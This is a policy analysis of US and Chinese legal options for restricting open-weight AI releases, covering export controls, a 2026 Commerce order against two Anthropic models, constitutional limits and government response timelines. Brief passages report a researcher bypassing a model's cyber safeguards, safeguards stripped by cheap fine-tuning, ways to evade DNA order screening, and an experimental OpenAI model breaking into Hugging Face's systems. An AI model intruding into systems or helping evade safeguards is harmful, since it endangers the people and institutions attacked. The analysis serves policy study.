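Commerce has already put some model weights on its control list, but deliberately left out open ones. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released an interim final rule that created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the new entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure BIS used as a rough measure of performance. Developers needed a licence to export the weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

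*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded publicly released weights. A developer whose model was above the compute threshold would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a foreign customer, but not to publish them.

Just Security has defended leaving open models out of export controls, arguing that the controls would be easy to evade and could harm innovation and American influence. It prefers assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release. But if a developer rejected the recommended form, the government would still need a legal power to enforce it.

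In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review found in July 2026 that Commerce had never removed the original rule from the regulations. Commerce planned to issue a replacement that would formally rescind it. Until then, in the National Law Review's view, Commerce could have started enforcing ECCN 4E091 again without notice. That would have done little to stop an open release, because the rule still excluded public weights.

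### A temporary classification

Commerce also has a holding category, 0Y521, for items that are not yet on the control list. It can put an item there because the item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Commerce publishes a description of the item, and the classification expires after a year unless Commerce extends it or gives the item a permanent entry.

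In January 2020, the Commerce Department used export-control category 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown suggests using the category for AI models once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has identified the technical features that concern it.

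The advantage over an is-informed letter is that every developer could see which models need a licence. A monitoring agency could also draft an entry in advance and settle the capability threshold last. But the category does not override the exclusion for published information, so Commerce would have to amend that too to be sure of stopping publication.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

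The Commerce Department first applied export controls to AI model access in June 2026. The controls covered two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around the safeguards and that officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive.

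Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

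The two sides disagreed about the danger. By Rozenshtein's account, former White House AI czar David Sacks said the bypass could provide a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, in effect arguing that the marginal risk was negligible. The government had published no threshold that could have settled the argument.

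On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but he kept the restriction on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 began to return on 1 July with additional safeguards, but the National Law Review reported later that month that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions.

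No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), the case was dismissed after access was restored.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The main objection to Lutnick's order in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that sending prompts to a hosted model and receiving answers doesn't "release" the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry still relied on.

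The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the Commerce Department could already control such use.

The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access amounts to a transfer of technology, because customers can extract a model's capabilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the executable version of ordinary software, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

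The other reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. This is more convincing for dangerous answers than for harmless ones, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreign use of the models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

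Lutnick's legal grounds were also narrower than his order. He relied on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he required licences for foreigners from every country. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section is broader, but it refers to technologies that agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment.

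### What the episode means for open weights

The objection about remote access largely disappears when a developer publishes weights, because anyone abroad who downloads them receives the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Commerce would therefore have a stronger argument that publishing weights is an export than it had against Anthropic, but it would also have to deal with the exclusion for published material. Harvard Law Review suggested that this exclusion might help even Anthropic, which had kept its weights private. A developer about to post weights publicly would have a much better claim to it.

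Commerce issued its order three days after Anthropic announced its models, which was soon enough for a hosted service but would have been too late for published weights. The order is still good evidence that Commerce can get a large American company to comply within hours.

An order against open weights would have to come before publication and would probably need to last longer than it did for Fable 5. Anthropic could add safeguards to Fable 5 and keep control of them after the model returned. The developer of an open model would have to show that its safeguards could survive modification by users, or that the model was not dangerous without them. A hold of two or three weeks would be useful only if that were long enough to determine whether either was true.

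Lutnick's method also has a political drawback. The R Street Institute objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that the government had imposed mandatory preclearance on a disfavoured company without published criteria, shortly after disclaiming such a system in its June executive order. Other companies could hurry their releases for fear of similar treatment. Applying one agreed threshold to every developer would reduce that fear.

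### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. An existing declaration can make this faster. Executive Order 13873, for instance, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology, although it mainly targeted imports.

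The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) can cover remote access more easily than export controls can. The Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review. But IEEPA is poorly suited to stopping a US company from giving away its own weights at home, because the government would have to identify a foreign interest in the transaction, perhaps that of the foreign users who would download the weights.

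The larger problem is the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate the export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception to block President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Legion LegalTech argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too. Weights that anyone can download and study might qualify more easily than a hosted service. The exception doesn't protect certain materials that export law already controls, so the government would have a better argument if it had put the weights on a control list first, though it might not need IEEPA then.

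### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used that power to justify its reporting requirement for AI developers. Officials could use the same power before Friday to ask for test results and the planned release date.

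Stopping publication would require a much more ambitious reading of the act, in which an order to withhold weights counts as allocating a material or service. But the act lets the government use its allocation power to control the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and critical to defence. Weights are hardly scarce, since anyone who has them can easily copy them. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so a government relying on them would have to check that they were still in force.

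### A new statute

Congress could avoid these problems by writing a law for dangerous models. The law could cover publication within the United States, specify the evidence needed, and let an agency briefly hold a release while it tests the weights. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create such a framework if the government is going to treat frontier models as national security assets. Days before Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous deployments, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

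Passing a law would take far longer than the four days in the example. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending when Mayer Brown analysed the June letters, more than five months after the House passed it. But if Congress created the power in advance, an agency could use it within a day. The monitor-first approach works better with such a law in place, even if officials never need to use it.

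### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits all of these powers, especially prior restraints, which are orders that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

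The closest precedents for AI weights come from encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1999 that the code was expressive enough for First Amendment protection and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. According to Lawfare, the government then settled and let Bernstein post his code, so the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

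The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online. The court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not strike down the export rules. It recognised that code also performs a function and that national security could justify regulating it.

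Unlike source code, which programmers can read, model weights are billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can simply read off. A Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that weights generally express nothing, so a government would restrict dangerous ones because of what they do. Courts have allowed restrictions based on function even for source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech.

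Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing large language models as models of expressive activity and arguing that the way developers make them gives them a strong claim to be pure speech. If courts agreed, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. If courts instead treated the restriction as aimed at the weights' function, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the restriction and that interest.

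The functional argument seems stronger for a narrow rule based on tested capabilities. A ban on weights that help people build cyberweapons doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, and it can leave the developer free to publish a paper about the model. But weights do communicate something, because researchers study them to learn how models work, and publishing them shares results that a paper can't fully reproduce. A ban on all weights above a compute threshold would be harder to defend because it would also stop a good deal of harmless research.

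In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The usual safeguards are clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. For weights, this could mean a published capability threshold and a hold that expires after a fixed number of days unless a judge extends it. The judge could see sensitive test results in private.

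An is-informed letter has almost none of these safeguards. Commerce can issue one without published standards, the licence requirement can last indefinitely, and the Export Control Reform Act limits ordinary judicial review of the department's decisions. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, and might win a temporary order allowing publication before the court decided the case. If the developer published under that order, the government might be unable to recover the weights even if it won on appeal.

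## Measures that remain once weights are public or come from abroad

Since 2025, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. A US order can't stop Moonshot AI or Z.ai from publishing. If a Chinese model crossed a trigger threshold, the US government could pressure only the companies and people around it, such as hosting sites, cloud services, chip suppliers and business users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

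Many of the available measures serve trade or security competition with China more than they reduce misuse.

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main purpose | Effect on a malicious user's private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Fewer casual downloads | Less misuse | None |
| Checks by cloud services | Closer watch on users of the largest models | Less misuse | None if the user owns enough hardware |
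| Chip and remote-access controls | Slower training of later Chinese models | Security competition | None |
| Government purchasing bans | Chinese models out of federal systems | Data and supply-chain security | None |
| Transaction bans | Less business use in the United States | Security and trade | Use may become illegal but is hard to detect |
| Sanctions on developers | Less money and technology for the developer | Security and trade | None |
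| Disclosure rules | Less use by well-known companies | Trade competition | None |
| DNA synthesis screening | Fewer dangerous orders filled | Less misuse | The copy still works, but DNA is harder to get |

### Hosting sites and cloud services

The government could require an American hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. It would have to decide whether the order also covered models that other people had built from the original. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Determined users could still get the weights from a foreign site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Removal makes more sense for derivatives with few legitimate uses, such as a version tuned to help with cyberattacks.

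Governments can exert more control over the largest models through cloud services. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of one Nvidia H200 chip. Most users will therefore rent computing power or use a hosted version. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer Chinese models to its customers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. A government could require these hosts to check who their customers are, filter dangerous requests and report abuse, which would restore some of the safeguards lost when a developer publishes a model's weights.

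A customer who rents bare machines is harder to monitor, because the cloud company may not know which model is running on them. Smaller models don't need a cloud. The Atlantic Council reports that laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters.

### Chips and remote access

On 16 November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, released rules on remote access to advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries' data centres.

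New US rules require a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other listed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The control can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already providing access above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

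The limit would slow training much more than it would slow use. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to estimates that ChinaTalk cites. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need about two years to train such a model. But the same chips could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3. Chinese developers can also use chips in China, so the rules reduce their total computing power by less than this comparison implies.

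The rules may face a legal challenge because they depart from BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to restrict remote access. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this kind of access since 2023.

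Chip controls take effect too slowly to help when a trigger concerns a model that a developer has already trained. They may also encourage open releases, because a company that lacks the computing power to run its model for users worldwide can still release the weights for others to run. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints, including a shortage of computing power.

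### Purchasing bans, transaction rules and sanctions

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a 2018 supply-chain security law to order federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and stop buying them. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports that the order took effect on 24 July 2026, although the department published it only on 20 October. Contractors that find DeepSeek products in their work for civilian agencies must report them within three business days. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the civilian order is broader because it includes products that other companies develop using DeepSeek.

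The civilian order is based on risks to the government as a user. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists the transfer of sensitive data to China, intelligence about Americans, and possible malware. The data risk is much greater for DeepSeek's online service than for weights on an agency's isolated servers. The order does not address criminals who use DeepSeek, and it does not ban private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In November, two House committee chairmen recommended extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted the models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

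Transaction rules could also affect private users. Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using information technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries. In 2024, Commerce used this authority to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. Free downloads are harder to restrict than commercial products, and the exception for informational materials, which complicates the use of emergency economic powers over exports, also applies to imports.

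A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a derivative that a US startup had improved. It also gives an example of how a ban would hinder defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work.

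The White House reportedly considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, according to *Open vs. closed*. The list requires licences for exports to named companies, so it can cut off chips and software, but it doesn't in itself prohibit Americans from downloading those companies' weights. Commerce put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this possibility in July 2026 as a punishment for intellectual property theft through distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Such a sanction would depend on how a company trained its model, so it could apply even if the model were harmless.

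### Disclosure

In November 2026, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to require companies to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Reuters' sources described the requirement as a way to discourage their use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

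Public pressure may already affect some companies. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models. A criminal group has no public reputation to protect and would ignore a disclosure rule.

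Some proposals would increase the supply of open weights. The House committees recommended a national initiative to build American open-weight models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Replacing a Chinese model with an equally capable American one could reduce dependence on China, but it would not reduce misuse unless the American model had more durable safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how effective such safeguards will ultimately be.

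### Acting downstream

NTIA's alternative was to leave the weights unrestricted and make the harmful act harder. For biological weapons, governments could do this by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence will often need to buy pieces of DNA. The company would compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If a sequence matches, staff check the customer's identity and purpose and can refuse the order or contact the authorities.

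Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model the customer used and doesn't depend on advance notice of a release. Suppose 100 people a year try to order dangerous DNA and screening misses 30% of them, so 30 succeed. If a new open model triples the number who try, cutting the miss rate to 10% keeps successes at 30.

This calculation assumes that nobody tries again. If every company independently misses 10% of dangerous orders, someone who tries five companies has a 41% chance of success. Companies therefore need to share information about suspicious customers, and a screening law has to cover every company. A buyer might also split an order into short pieces, make the DNA on a laboratory machine, or disguise the sequence with an AI design tool. A capable model could explain some of these methods, so officials should test whether models help people evade screening as well as do the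 biology.

A 2024 federal framework made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that screen orders. This would not deter a malicious buyer who had no grant and could find a company that didn't screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

Cyberattacks don't depend on a comparable supplier, so the nearest equivalent is to give defenders early access to capable closed models, letting them find and fix flaws before open models catch up. The longest part of the recommendations from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

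### China's own limits on open release

China has started building a system that could limit open releases, but its published proposals would let most of them continue. By July 2026, its Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to Reuters reporting described in CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In a speech days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for monitoring and early-warning systems.

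Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was moving towards "tiered governance". Developers would publish basic models freely, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The draft export controls of 16 October fit this description fairly well. CNAS described them that month, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights.

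China's draft export controls do not cover technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source development would also qualify for automatic licensing, which lets an export proceed once the company has registered it. Kimi K3's published weights would therefore remain exempt, but an unpublished successor of the same size could need a licence. According to Shivam, the controls would not restrict access through websites and APIs.

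A temporary duty to register exports in advance took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of China's export catalogue and interprets it as an attempt to gather data before deciding what to license. The duty closely resembles the monitor-first approach and could give Beijing the advance notice of releases that Washington lacks. It is not entirely clear that publishing weights triggers the duty, although the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

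Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had expected a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, but open releases continued. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese developers had started keeping their latest weights private, and cites the view that they couldn't afford to train expensive models and give them away.

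If China did hold back its most capable models, a US restriction on American open weights would be more effective, because users would have fewer foreign substitutes. The US government would also have more time before a dangerous capability became public. But it could not download and test the withheld models, and it would depend on Beijing's judgement of which ones were safe to publish. The two governments share some concerns. China's Commerce Ministry has cited AI that autonomously writes malicious code, which could be a basis for agreeing on thresholds. However, the Chinese controls also protect intellectual property, so a model that China withheld would not necessarily be dangerous.

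### Does restriction displace the risk?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives may move the risk elsewhere. Many countries lack the chips to train their own models, so open weights are one of their main routes to independent AI. He expects that if they lost access, users would turn to informal channels, foreign clouds, and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators would see less.

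The events of June 2026 offer some support for this. Within days of the US export order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and marketed it as a model that customers could use without worrying about borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare regards the timing as deliberate. But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order is a much more plausible explanation for the timing and marketing than for the model's existence.

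Gomes's other evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how much misuse remains after a restriction or whether the remaining users are more dangerous than those who would have used an unrestricted model.

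His argument is strongest when applied to a broad ban on models with many legitimate users. It is weaker for a narrow restriction on a model that gives substantial help with weapons, because even an imperfect restriction could reduce the number of people who obtain the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that open releases are irreversible. A government that waits because some users will evade a restriction therefore loses the chance to impose it on everyone else.

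Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not solve the fine-tuning problem, since researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can at least cut off customers who do this.

Gomes proposes building safeguards into AI chips. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips that missed regular compliance checks would lose some of their capabilities. This could eventually affect private copies, which hardly any other measure can do. But Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would remain outside the system for years and that the main difficulty would be getting manufacturers to adopt it. Chinese chipmakers would also have to take part, or users could run restricted models on Chinese chips.

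## Government response time against the speed of release and copying

To stop an open-weight release, officials have to notice a warning, assess how serious it is, decide what to do and put the decision into legal effect. If N, A, D and E are the number of days these steps take, and W is the number of days from the first warning to the open release, prevention requires:

N + A + D + E < W

W depends on what the first warning is. If the first warning is a closed model with the dangerous capability, W is roughly the lag between closed and open models, which recent estimates put at about three to eight months. If it is the open developer's own announcement, W may be a few days. As Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. It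 released them on that date.

### Noticing and assessing

Officials can notice a problem quickly if a company tells them about it. In June 2026, Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic three days after the announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

But governments can be slow to act even after they notice a problem. A BIS rule of October 2023 left a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips abroad, and The National Law Review describes how data centres in Southeast Asia then grew to supply them. BIS closed the gap 37 months later. Its January 2025 rule on AI exports would have limited these rentals, so officials spent at least the last 22 of those months deciding what to do about a problem they already knew about.

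Assessment times are easier to measure, because CAISI dates its reports.

| Model | Release | CAISI's published assessment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days or less |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 as a service; weights promised by 27 July | 23 July 2026 (preliminary, with UK AISI) | 7 days |

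Some of this delay comes from publishing rather than testing. CAISI (2026) completed its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after release, and published the results nine days later. Officials could have acted on them in the meantime.

Of the four assessments, only the one of Kimi K3 came out before the promised release date for the weights, by four days. It was also the least thorough, because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited UK AISI and CAISI to selected cyber tests. Their overall score for it had a wider margin of error than the scores for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public, which would be too late to prevent their release.

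Even CAISI's longer assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover everything a government would want to know before restricting a model. CAISI tested whether people could get around the safeguards by prompting, but did not test any version with the built-in refusals removed, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Testing modified versions for another week or so would bring the assessment to about 30 days.

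### Deciding and taking effect

The Commerce Department can make a directed letter effective almost immediately. Seven hours after Anthropic received its letter, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had disabled both models.

A public rule usually takes much longer. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, and the replacement took effect only 18 months later. According to the National Law Review, Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Commerce then promised in its regulatory plan to issue a replacement by the end of September. BIS announced the new rule on 15 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date.

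The last four days of this process show that formal publication can be quick once officials have agreed on a text. Reaching that agreement took longer. BIS (2026) described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it.

BIS also saved time by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Under ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, considers the comments and then issues a final rule. BIS's 2024 reporting rule for AI developers followed the ordinary process and was still unfinished after four months.

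A rule can also be in force for some time before it changes what companies do. Jones Day describes a 90-day grace period in the November rule, which lasts until 17 February 2027. This is reasonable for a continuing business relationship, but a similar grace period would defeat the purpose of a rule on model weights, because a developer could publish the weights on the first day of the period.

### Copying in the first hours, days and weeks

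A user needs only one complete download to keep a model permanently. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) puts the download size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 1.56 terabytes. That would take about three and a half hours at a steady one gigabit per second, or 21 minutes in a data centre with a connection ten times faster. Someone with the slower connection could have downloaded the model twice in the seven hours between Commerce's letter to Anthropic and Kahn's report.

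Anyone with enough hardware can use these copies almost immediately. According to CafeF, Huawei said its Ascend chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release. Running the model takes a server with about eight specialised chips, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent.

Compressed versions of a model store each weight with fewer bits, so they need less hardware. Outsiders often make them within days of a release, but some developers now make their own. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes weights in a four-bit format that the developer prepared for during training. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* estimates that compressing Kimi K3.1 Pro from 16 bits to four reduces its storage from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. Compression doesn't necessarily make a model much worse. CAISI used an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 and reproduced Z.ai's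 reported scores on two tests.

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is an early example of how fast a model can be copied and adapted. Meta announced the model on 24 February and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run a compressed version of the model on a MacBook. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version they had fine-tuned to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people could still share the files directly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta with questions about the leak on 6 June, about three months after it happened and too late for Meta or the government to recover the weights.

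In the weeks after a release, hosting companies and developers of other models can make it more accessible. NVIDIA (2026) lists GLM-5.2 as available on Hugging Face on 16 June and on NVIDIA's hosted service on 2 July. NVIDIA, an American company, was therefore offering the model to developers six days before CAISI finished assessing it. Developers also build derivatives of released models. By mid-2026, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the National Law Review.

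Download counts from the first month also vary widely. In its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, CAISI found that a month after release, the model had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, had at the same age. Slow adoption gives a government more time to discourage ordinary businesses from depending on a model, but not to keep it from a malicious group, which could be among the first to download it.

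### Slow and fast routes against the open-closed lag

The following example starts when a closed model first has a dangerous capability. Officials take 14 days to notice the capability and 30 to assess it. The two routes differ only in how the government restricts open equivalents.

In the example, ordinary rulemaking takes nine months to agree on a text, about the time between the February 2026 draft and the November rule. Public comment takes another 60 days, and the final rule takes effect 30 days after publication, the usual minimum for US rules. This estimate favors the government because it leaves out the time needed to write the first draft and to revise the text after the comments. For a prepared order, officials have already agreed on the threshold and the legal text, so they need three days to confirm that the test results meet the threshold and one day to put the order into effect.

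| Step | Ordinary rulemaking | Prepared order |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 14 days | 14 days |
| Assessing | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deciding | 330 days | 3 days |
| Taking effect | 30 days | 1 day |
| Total | 404 days | 48 days |
| With a lag of 4 months (122 days) | 282 days late | 74 days to spare |
| With a lag of 8 months (243 days) | 161 days late | 195 days to spare |

Ordinary rulemaking is too slow under either lag. Even if officials noticed and assessed the capability instantly, the rule would come 117 days late under the longer lag. It could still apply to later models, but several might already be out by then. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3, and at that rate it would launch about four more models while the rule was being made.

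The prepared order works with both lags as long as it applies to a whole class of models. Officials have much less time if they wait for a developer to announce a particular model before considering it. With Kimi K3, seven days of testing, three to decide and one for the order to take effect would have used all 11 days before the promised release date, even if officials had noticed the announcement immediately. A US order could not have stopped Moonshot AI, but an American developer could follow the same timetable. Officials would therefore need to decide on the class during the open-closed lag, so that after an announcement they only need a short check of whether the model belongs to it.

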